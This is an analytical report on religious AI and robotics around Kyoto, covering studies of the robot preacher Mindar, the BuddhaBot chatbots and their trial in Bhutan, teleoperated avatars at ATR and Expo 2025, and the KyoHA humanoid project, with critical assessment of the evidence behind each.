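Visitors also rated the credibility of both preachers, including the one they had not heard. The human averaged 3.51 out of 5 and Mindar 3.12. One of the four questions was whether the preacher believed the sermon, and two more were about treating others well "because religion told them so". Anyone who thinks machines have no beliefs has good reason to mark Mindar down on all three, so the small gap is surprising. These visitors lived in Japan and on average found the human more credible, which fits Baffelli's doubts that Japan is a nation of robot lovers.

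The donation result is harder to interpret because this was a quasi-experiment, and the two groups were different before anyone asked them for money. Only 39% of the Mindar group believed in God, against 62% of the other group. The sermons also differed. Mindar gave the same one each time, with projections and sound effects, while the human priests varied theirs and used no effects. People who kept the money may have disliked the sermon or its effects rather than the robot.

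After Jackson and colleagues adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, the odds of giving were still 44% lower in the Mindar group, with a margin of error from 7% to 66%. The adjustment helps, but it covers only what the survey measured, and the paper's figures for earlier donations are inconsistent. No adjustment could separate the robot's effect from that of its sermon or building, because the three always came together.

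The credibility ratings support the theory only in part. The gap in giving was large among visitors who thought highly of the human preacher and close to zero among those who did not. But the gap did not detectably vary with how credible visitors found Mindar. If people gave less because they found the robot unconvincing, the gap should have been smaller among those who found it credible.

Visitors might also have decided that a temple with an android does not need their money. To check this, Jackson and colleagues described Kodaiji to 100 people online and mentioned Mindar to about half of them. According to the paper's supplement, both groups thought the temple about equally rich and its monks about equally hard-working. The check is weak, though, because none of these people had seen Mindar in person.

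### Two further experiments

The second study fixed the main faults of the first. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, the team randomly assigned each day to either a robot or a human preacher. Both gave the same sermon, from two chapters of the *Tao Te Ching*, in the same place. The 239 participants each received five Singapore dollars and could donate some of it.

Visitors who heard the robot gave less money, and fewer of them agreed to hand out flyers for the temple. They rated the preacher 1.15 points lower on the five-point credibility scale and the temple 0.80 points lower. They were slightly less willing to pass on the sermon's message, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

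That last result may not be reliable. The team assigned whole days, at most about fourteen over the two-week study, but the analysis treated each visitor as separately assigned. People who visit on the same day share the same crowd and weather, and ignoring this tends to make results look more certain than they are. The difference in donations was much clearer, so correcting for this is less likely to erase it.

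The third study used no robot body or voice. Jackson and colleagues showed 274 Americans recruited as Christians a short sermon that Jackson had written. They told some participants that a preacher had written it and others that an AI program had. Participants then imagined hearing the sermon at their own place of worship.

| Average rating out of 10 | Told a preacher wrote it | Told an AI wrote it |
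|---|---|---|
| Religious commitment | 6.41 | 5.41 |
| Author's credibility | 7.55 | 4.40 |
| Author's capacity to think and feel | 8.57 | 3.28 |
| Author's likability | 7.65 | 4.13 |

Everyone read the same words, so the label alone must have caused the difference, and a clumsy voice or an ugly machine cannot be the only explanation. The study does not show that credibility was the cause, because participants also liked the supposed AI author much less, and the analysis found that both ratings could account for part of the drop. The commitment was also hypothetical.

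The studies make it fairly likely that people find a sermon less credible when they think it comes from a machine. The word "undermines" in the title is stronger than the evidence supports, because keeping a few dollars on the way out of a temple is a small act, and nobody checked whether participants prayed less or stayed away a month later. The machine's text was also fixed in all three studies, whereas Kumagai's systems reply to a person's own question, and people might respond to that quite differently.

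### From scripture search to generated advice

Kumagai is a professor and a temple abbot. According to Kyodo, the project began around 2014, when an acquaintance from a temple came to him worried about the decline of Buddhism in Japan. Kumagai and Toshikazu Furuya, who runs the Kyoto startup Teraverse, announced the first BuddhaBot in March 2021.

This version replies with text from a set of questions and answers that the team prepared from early Buddhist scriptures, rather than writing its own. It uses Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors, so the chatbot can look for the stored text closest in meaning to what the user typed.

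An invented example with only two numbers per vector shows the principle. Suppose a user asks, "How do I stop being angry with my brother?" and the program turns this into (0.6, 0.8). A passage about overcoming anger has the vector (0.8, 0.6), and one about giving away possessions has (1, 0). These vectors all have a length of 1, so the program can measure similarity by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results:

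- Anger: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96
- Possessions: 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.60

The user receives the passage about anger because it scores higher. The words come from scripture, but even the closest match may not fit the question well. Ancient texts have little to offer someone who asks about unpaid overtime. According to Namgay (2025), in *Bhutan introduces BuddhaBot*, Kumagai said the old version often struggled to give clear, detailed answers.

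BuddhaBot-Plus, from July 2023, was meant to solve this. It first quotes a scripture, as before, and ChatGPT then writes an interpretation and further explanation. The group has since used ChatGPT with other religious texts.

| System | Announced | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| BuddhaBot | March 2021 | *Sutta Nipata*; later the *Dhammapada* and *Udanavarga* |
| BuddhaBot-Plus | July 2023 | The same scriptures, with explanations by ChatGPT |
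| ShinranBot | September 2023 | A hymn by Shinran, the Japanese founder of a Pure Land school |
| VasubandhuBot | September 2023 | A treatise by the Indian philosopher Vasubandhu |
| Catechism Bot | December 2025 | Protestant catechisms, including Luther's *Small Catechism* and the *Westminster Shorter Catechism* |

Catechisms suit this kind of program because they already consist of questions and answers. But the Lutheran and Westminster texts differ on whether Christ's body is physically present in the bread at communion. A chatbot that uses both would have to make clear which one it is following, or it could give an answer that neither church accepts.

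### Whether scripture makes the answers reliable

Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025) acknowledges that it is often unclear where ChatGPT gets its information. It states that BuddhaBot-Plus has learned from original texts, "thus solving the issue of information sources".

If the chatbot quotes a verse and names the scripture, a reader can look up the verse but can't check the explanation in the same way. The university says ChatGPT generates the explanation from OpenAI's language model, which learned from a vast amount of other text. The explanation could misinterpret the verse, mix in ideas from another school of Buddhism, or add modern self-help advice that the verse does not support. Putting a genuine quotation first may make such mistakes harder to notice, because the whole answer then looks as if it came from scripture.

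In the same announcement, the team said one academic benefit was that the AI could produce new interpretations of Buddhist thought. These may interest philosophers, but they add to the difficulty for a monk who wants to know what a text means and needs to be able to tell new interpretations from established ones.

Kyodo reported from Bhutan that Choten Dorji, a senior official of the country's monastic body, asked the chatbot how to stop feeling jealous. The part of its reply that Kyodo quoted recommended following the *Dhammapada*, purifying the mind and practising compassion, but did not cite a verse. Dorji praised the system as "truthful" and said it "never lies". The advice seems harmless and broadly Buddhist, but no system that generates its explanations warrants that much confidence, and Dorji belongs to the organisation that is supposed to be testing it.

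By February 2026 the team had become more careful. In its announcement of a new robot, Kyoto University said only that using original texts was meant to make sources more transparent. This claim is reasonable, and scholars could test it fairly easily by taking a few hundred answers and counting how often the quoted passage is accurate and how often it supports the explanation that follows.

### The trial in Bhutan

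The group had not released the system publicly because no Buddhist community had formally asked it to. Bhutan's Central Monastic Body then did, and the two sides agreed on a staged plan. Between 100 and 200 monks would try the English version in the financial year starting in April 2025, and the partners would draft guidelines for its use. They would then hold another trial in the capital, Thimphu, and revise the guidelines. The Japan Times (2025) reported that all monks could have access as early as March 2027, after which Bhutan would consider opening the system to ordinary citizens.

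Starting with monks makes sense because they are more likely than most users to notice a wrong interpretation, but the chatbot may not have the right texts for them. Bhutan follows Tibetan Buddhism, which relies heavily on later philosophical and ritual works, while the chatbot's texts in early 2025 were early scriptures. The team planned to add later philosophy, including Nagarjuna's main treatise, which Tibetan schools study closely.

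Dorji told Namgay that students at two institutions, one of them Tango Buddhist College, would test the chatbot for six months, and that other monasteries would follow if the trial went well. The first trial was under way by the autumn, according to Kyoto University's *Article on “BuddhaBot” Developed by Prof. Kumagai Published in Business Bhutan* (2025). Dorji's demonstration for Kyodo took place in late January, probably in 2026. The partners do not appear to have published any results or guidelines since then, so it is hard to know what would count as success or how many errors the monks found.

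In a Nikkei article about the 2025 Kyoto Conference, which brought together philosophers and business people, the philosopher Markus Gabriel named BuddhaBot as an example of how AI could contribute to humanity's moral progress. Kyoto University's *Buddhist AI Chatbot “BuddhaBot” developed by Prof. Kumagai featured in Nikkei* (2025) summarises his view. Gabriel was describing the chatbot's potential. To show that it has this effect, researchers would need evidence that people who consult it come to treat others better, or at least think more carefully about how they should.

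### Buddharoid

Feedback from Bhutan also led the group to build a robot. Researchers told Jiji Press, in *Japanese Group Develops Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot* (2026), that the Bhutanese side thought a physical form would be important in religious settings. In February 2026 the team presented Buddharoid at Shoren-in, a Kyoto temple. It combines BuddhaBot-Plus with a Unitree G1, a Chinese-made humanoid about 130 centimetres tall. The robot recognises spoken questions and speaks the chatbot's answers in a young man's voice. The Kyoto company XNOVA programmed it to walk slowly, bow and press its palms together.

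Unlike Mindar, Buddharoid can respond to what a visitor says. When a journalist at the presentation confessed to worrying too much, AFP reported that the robot advised against following thoughts blindly and suggested calming the mind and letting go of the thought. A priest at Shoren-in asked which teachings society needs today, and the robot recommended not hurting others, following rules and keeping a calm mind. These answers are sensible but very general, and a few exchanges in front of the press cannot show how the robot would respond to someone grieving or suicidal.

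The robot's body doesn't make the answers more accurate, since the software is the same, but it could make people trust them more or less. Monastic work clothes and a bow may lend the advice authority, but the results from Kodaiji and Singapore suggest that people may think less of a preacher, and perhaps of the temple, when the preacher is a robot.

This is a problem for Kumagai, who hopes robots can help temples that lack priests. He told Jiji Press that up to 30% of Japan's temples could close by 2040, mainly because monks have no successors. A robot could keep a temple's services going but reduce demand for them if it also puts visitors off. Kumagai's best counterargument is that people may tell a robot about worries they would hide from a person. Jackson and colleagues did not test private conversations, so their results do not settle this.

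Jack Meng-Tat Chia, a historian at the National University of Singapore, doubts that such machines can replace people. In NUS's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* (2026), he points out that Buddhists already use AI for less visible work, such as translating scriptures and digitising fragile manuscripts. These uses do not depend on whether a machine can be a spiritual guide, and specialists can check the results against the originals.

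The team has not put Buddharoid on sale and uses it only at events. Kumagai wants monks to work alongside it first, and then to discuss how far it should assist or replace them. The university also calls for study of dependence on chatbots, physical safety and what a ritual might lose when a robot performs it. Neither the university's announcement nor the AFP and Jiji Press reports include an evaluation with users.

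## Demonstrations and public programmes in Keihanna Science City, the prefecture and the city

Buddharoid is one of many robots from the Kyoto area that people meet mainly at events. Laboratories in the hills south of the city regularly show their robots to visiting students, officials and business groups, and Kyoto Prefecture now owns androids from Expo 2025. Researchers have also published trials for some of these projects, so readers can compare what audiences saw with what the teams measured.

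### The science city and ATR

Keihanna Science City, officially called Kansai Science City, covers parts of Kyoto, Osaka and Nara prefectures. According to *Keihanna Campus*, from the national research institute RIKEN, the city has more than 150 research, academic and cultural facilities in 12 separate clusters. RIKEN has several teams in the building of the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR), a research company in the town of Seika, on the Kyoto side.

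ATR grew out of the privatisation of Japan's telephone monopoly in 1985. The government used its one-third holding in the successor company, NTT, to set up a fund for private research. The fund invested only in companies, so the business federation behind ATR reluctantly set it up as a stock company, although its main purpose was basic research. Makoto Nagao, the Kyoto University engineer who proposed translation by analogy, chaired the committee that planned ATR's research. ATR says it started work in Osaka in 1986 and moved to its present buildings in April 1989.

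The fund paid up to 70% of research costs, normally for no more than seven years, and private companies invested alongside it. This arrangement ended in 2001. ATR had hoped to support itself through licences and products, but these earned too little. It now competes for public grants and works with companies. In 2009 more than 50 of its researchers in speech translation and immersive communication moved to NICT, a national institute. ATR's main fields today are brain science, robots and avatars, and wireless communication.

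ATR's *Basic Research That Shaped the Future* claims some of the credit for generative AI. Its best-known example is a 1989 proof that a neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. The proof is important, but it does not explain how to train such a network, and other researchers published similar proofs that year. Current products descend more directly from ATR's 1988 work on recognising speech sounds with neural networks.

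ATR depends on grants and partnerships, so it has good reason to show its work often. In November 2026 alone, it received Canadian startups, two groups of students and consuls-general from ten countries, among others (ATR, 2026). Some of these visitors shook hands with avatars or watched a humanoid robot ride a skateboard.

### Reading pictures from the brain

In one of ATR's best-known experiments, from 2008, Yoichi Miyawaki, Yukiyasu Kamitani and colleagues reconstructed simple pictures from the brain activity of people looking at them. Kamitani worked at ATR and later became a professor at Kyoto University.

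The participants lay in a scanner and looked at grids of 10 by 10 squares, each either flickering or grey. From several hundred random grids, a program learned how activity in the visual part of the brain varied with the contrast in small patches of the picture. When a participant saw a new grid, the program estimated the contrast of each patch separately and combined the estimates into an image. It could reconstruct letters and simple shapes, although it had trained only on random patterns. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible grids, or about 10³⁰, so the program could not have been picking from a stored set of pictures.

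The method needed a cooperative person, a large scanner and separate training for each brain. In 2013 Kamitani's group used a similar approach to identify types of objects that people had seen in dreams as they fell asleep. Its accuracy was above chance but far from perfect. The group later used deep neural networks to reconstruct photographs.

Generative AI has since made such reconstructions look much sharper, but a good image generator can produce a convincing picture from very little information about the brain. Kamitani's group warned about this in 2024, after finding that some recent methods performed much worse on a different dataset.

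ATR also tries to teach people to change their brain activity through neurofeedback, in which people in a scanner receive a running score for some feature of that activity and learn to alter it. In 2026 ATR reported that training particular connections between brain regions reduced symptoms linked to depressive rumination, a habit of dwelling on negative thoughts, with little effect on unrelated symptoms. The study had more participants than the earlier work it repeated, which makes the result more persuasive than that of a single small study.

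### What the operator does and what the robot does

Hiroshi Ishiguro, who worked on both ERICA and Mindar, connects many of the android projects in and around Kyoto. He directs a laboratory at ATR named after him. He also leads a national project on cybernetic avatars, which include on-screen figures and remotely operated robots (Asami, 2026, *Greeting*).

*Designing robot-to-robot interaction to support early-stage engagement* (Suemitsu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple example that Osaka University and ATR tried out in a commercial complex in Osaka. The avatar was a puppet-like robot in black clothes and sunglasses, flanked by a robot sheep and a robot dog.

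1. The operator watches the corridor through a webcam and hears passersby through a headset.
2. When the operator speaks, a loudspeaker beside the avatar plays the words immediately. The operator can also choose one of 13 gestures, such as waving or bowing, in a web browser.
3. The sheep and the dog respond without any help, praising the avatar with phrases such as "Amazing!" and "Genius!"

The two animals' software measures only how loud the operator's microphone signal is, in slices of about 23 milliseconds, so the animals do not understand what the operator says. An utterance begins when the loudness passes a threshold, and it ends at the first quiet slice at least half a second later. If the utterance has lasted three seconds or more, the program picks one of nine recorded compliments at random. A long sentence may get no response if the operator pauses for breath after two seconds, because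 the program treats the pause as the end of the utterance.

### The trial in Osaka

The team tested whether the praise would draw people to the avatar. On three weekdays in July 2023, it ran three versions for half an hour each, in a different order each day. Two annotators from outside the team then coded the behaviour of 1,379 passersby from the video.

| Version | Passersby | Looked at the avatar | Approached it | Talked to it | Took a flyer |
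|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar speaks, animals praise it | 479 | 318 (66%) | 19 (4.0%) | 6 | 4 |
| Only the avatar speaks | 478 | 298 (62%) | 3 (0.6%) | 1 | 0 |
| Only the animals speak | 422 | 245 (58%) | 4 (0.9%) | 0 | 4 |

Of the four behaviours tested, only approaching showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The odds that someone would approach were 6.7 times higher with the praise than with the avatar speaking alone, but the margin of error ran from 1.4 to 32 because only 26 people approached. Five of the six people who talked to the praised avatar did so in the same half-hour, so those five could have been a single group.

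It is also unclear why the praise worked. Suemitsu and colleagues had thought people might notice the avatar because other robots were paying attention to it, but three talking robots may just be livelier than one. The team did not measure how much the robots spoke or moved in each version. Even in the best version, 96% of passersby did not approach, which matters to a shop deciding whether to pay an operator.

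### One operator and many robots

The sheep and the dog need no supervision, but they do no useful work. One person can run several working avatars only if each robot handles the routine parts of its job and calls the operator when it gets stuck.

Shiomi, Kanda and colleagues (2011) tested this idea at a train station with a guide robot from ATR. The robot asked for help in 84.7% of the situations where help was needed. The operator controlled the robot 25% of the time, and the robot successfully guided 68% of visitors.

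If each of four robots needs help 25% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least two need it at the same moment is 1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or about 26%. With one operator for all four, a visitor would often have to wait. With two robots, the chance is about 6%.

The same calculation applies to the plan at Kyoto University for one person to run 100 avatars that do 99% of the work themselves. If this means that each robot needs help 1% of the time, the chance that two or more need help at once is again about 26%. One person would be very busy helping a hundred of these robots, even though each would rarely need help.

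Demonstrations have involved increasing numbers of avatars. At an earlier stage of Ishiguro's project, the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) reported that one person could operate five physical avatars. JST's *Progress Report* describes a later test in which two operators controlled more than ten robots of different types, still about five per person, in five simulated settings, including a hospital, a home and an office. El Hafi (2025) lists a demonstration of one operator with 15 avatars at Avatar Land, a public event in Osaka.

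These events show that the software can connect many robots to one person. They are weaker evidence that one person can manage many robots, because JST does not report how often the operators had to step in or how many tasks failed. A simulated hospital also has no real patients who might call at the same time.

The organisers of Avatar Land, a 19-day event, used it to ask the public about fully autonomous avatars, according to *Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025). Of the 2,285 visitors who completed a survey there, only 333 had interacted with the fully autonomous robots. Like the people who booked Mindar's sermons, they may have been keener on robots than most people.

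### Six months at the Expo

The project held its largest demonstration at Expo 2025 in Osaka, where Ishiguro's team showed its androids and avatars in the Future of Life pavilion. ATR helped run the pavilion for 184 days and later gave staff an internal award for operating it safely and reliably.

*Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (Shinkawa, Nakajima and colleagues, 2026) describes one robot there in much more detail. Yui is an android 120 centimetres tall with 55 independently controlled movements. An operator wears a headset that tracks their eyes, face, head and hands, and Yui copies their movements. The operator sees and hears through cameras and microphones in Yui's head.

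Two Yui robots said goodbye to visitors on 113 days and ran for about 1,131 hours in total. For most of that time they played back performances that trained researchers had recorded, because the pavilion was open for about 11 hours a day and continuous live operation was impractical. Researchers controlled the robots live when an operator was free, or for special visitors and the media. Journalists were therefore more likely than ordinary visitors to meet a Yui that a person was controlling, so even an accurate news report could have given readers the wrong idea of the exhibition.

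Motors and other parts failed during the six months, and serious faults stopped the exhibition for several days at a time. The batteries wore down so much that the robots ran on mains power for the last two weeks. The exhibition provided useful evidence about durability, since a laboratory study would rarely run a robot for so long. But the team did not survey visitors at the Expo, and its remarks about how well visitors accepted Yui are based on watching them approach, respond and take photographs.

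Shinkawa and colleagues did use questionnaires at a later event in Kanazawa, on Japan's west coast. Fifty-two members of the public operated Yui and 49 others talked to it, for about two minutes each. About 90% of the operators and 84% of their partners said they would like to use such a system. But only 56% of the operators compared it favourably with a video call, which is far cheaper, and 31% compared it unfavourably. The team discarded the answers of 15 of the 118 participants because of malfunctions.

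### Robots that respond to feelings

RIKEN's Guardian Robot Project, which works in ATR's building, aims to develop robots that, unlike Ishiguro's avatars, support people without an operator. Its teams study dialogue, psychology, how robots perceive their surroundings and how they learn to move.

In November 2025 the project presented joint research with Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics at ATR. The event was titled *Technology Development and Demonstration Research for Robots That Sense the Human Mind* (RIKEN, 2025). A robot can only infer a person's state of mind from signs such as their face, voice and movements. To test how accurate these inferences are, researchers would need to compare them with what people say they feel, and include people who hide their feelings.

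The project also planned to take a robot called Indy to CEATEC, a technology fair near Tokyo, in October 2026. According to RIKEN's *The robot “Indy” exhibiting at “CEATEC”* (2026), the session was about force control, which lets a robot adjust how hard it pushes or grips. Without force control, a robot that helps people physically could easily hurt them.

In October 2026 ATR announced the results of a 24-month trial in which a robot listened to patients in psychiatric day care. Patients chose new topics about goals and enjoyment in more than 80% of dialogues, and ATR said that the conversations improved well-being. Showing that the conversations caused the improvement would require a comparison with similar patients who had the same care without the robot, since people's moods can change a great deal in two years.

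### A humanoid built in Japan

The Kyoto Humanoid Association (KyoHA) wants to build humanoid robots entirely in Japan. Its founders were Waseda University in Tokyo, the Kyoto electronics maker Murata, the Kyoto robot company tmsuk and the technology firm SRE Holdings. In their founding charter, *京都ヒューマノイドアソシエーション設立趣意書* (2025), they argued that Japan had fallen behind the United States and China, and that existing humanoids were suitable for demonstrations but not for sustained work.

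The charter promised a prototype rescue robot by the end of December 2026. It would be up to 3 metres tall, weigh up to 300 kilograms, carry at least 100 kilograms and walk at about 5 kilometres an hour. A model ready for mass production would follow by March 2029. The founders hoped that Japan's planned disaster agency would adopt it.

By October 2025 the association had more members and a more cautious plan. It now intended to build a first prototype from general-purpose parts by March 2026, mainly to find the technical problems, and a second at the end of the year (KyoHA, 2025). After the first prototype, the work would split between a powerful model for disasters and construction and an agile, adult-sized model for Japanese researchers. *Japan's humanoid robot alliance expands to counter Chinese dominance*, a trade press article by Chiang and Hsiao, gave 2027 as the target for mass production,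 earlier than the charter's date.

On 28 April 2026 the developers showed journalists in Kyoto a prototype called Seimei. Kyodo News' *Domestically developed humanoid robot* (2026) gives its height as 140 centimetres and its weight as 49 kilograms, and names the car-parts maker Aisin among the companies involved. This was probably the first prototype, about a month late.

Seimei shows that the partners can build a humanoid together, but it is far from the rescue robot. To meet the charter's target, a robot would have to carry at least twice Seimei's weight, presumably over rubble. The association does not appear to have shown such a machine by early December 2026, a few weeks before its deadline. A press demonstration would be weak proof, because the charter's standard was sustained work in place of people. Hours of operation in a realistic disaster exercise, with a count of falls and repairs,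 would be better evidence.

The members may benefit even if the rescue robot never goes on sale. Murata says in *New Mobility & Robotics Field* that it aims to gain experience in developing robot components and has no plans to sell robots directly.

### What local government does

Kyoto Prefecture's clearest role in these projects is as an owner and host. After the Expo, it received androids from the Future of Life pavilion free of charge. The prefecture's *アンドロイドお披露目記念シンポジウム* invited the public to see some of them on 21 and 22 February 2026 at a prefectural innovation centre in Keihanna. The governor, Takatoshi Nishiwaki, was to open the event, and Ishiguro was to speak. The prefecture allocated places by lottery, with 150 for the first showing and 200 for each of the other six. Visitors would watch a roughly 35-minute film about the pavilion and then look at the androids.

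The prefecture can use such an exhibition to gauge how many people are curious about androids, but not whether the androids could do anything useful for residents. Androids acquired for free may also be expensive to maintain, judging by Yui's worn motors and batteries.

The yearly Kyoto Smart City Expo is more commercial. Companies, researchers and officials meet there to show technology for cities and look for business partners. The organisers scheduled the 2026 expo for 8 and 9 October in Keihanna, across the street from ATR's open house, *Creating the Future of Life Together with Kyoto Prefecture*. The city government supports robotics in a smaller way, by publishing KyoHA's charter and plans on one of its websites. This helps the association find members, but it doesn't show that the city has paid for a robot or intends to use one.

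The exhibition and trade fair are publicity, and none of these activities, including the prefecture's acceptance of an android, sets rules for companies or officials who use AI. A system affects residents more directly when a public body uses it to make decisions. In 2016 the Kyoto Prefectural Police introduced software that used past crime records to predict where and when offences were likely, to help officers plan patrols. A later fall in crime would not be enough to show that the software worked, because recorded crime was already falling across Japan. Police would need to compare similar districts with and without the predictions, and to check for a feedback effect in which extra patrols record more minor offences and the software then sends still more patrols to the same streets.

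Hitachi's laboratory at Kyoto University has used AI to advise on policy. In 2017 the laboratory and university researchers published a simulation of Japan's future up to about 2050. They linked 149 social indicators in a causal model, ran it about 20,000 times with different assumptions and grouped the outcomes. They found that the main choice was between concentrating Japan in its big cities and spreading more people and jobs to the regions. They expected the country to commit to one path within eight to ten years, between 2025 and 2027, and recommended the regional one.

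The simulation helps show which assumptions lead to which futures, but running it 20,000 times does not make the assumed links between indicators correct. The preference for the regional path also depends on how the researchers weighed goals such as equality and economic growth. Their recommendation had no legal force, so governments would still have had to decide for themselves what to do.
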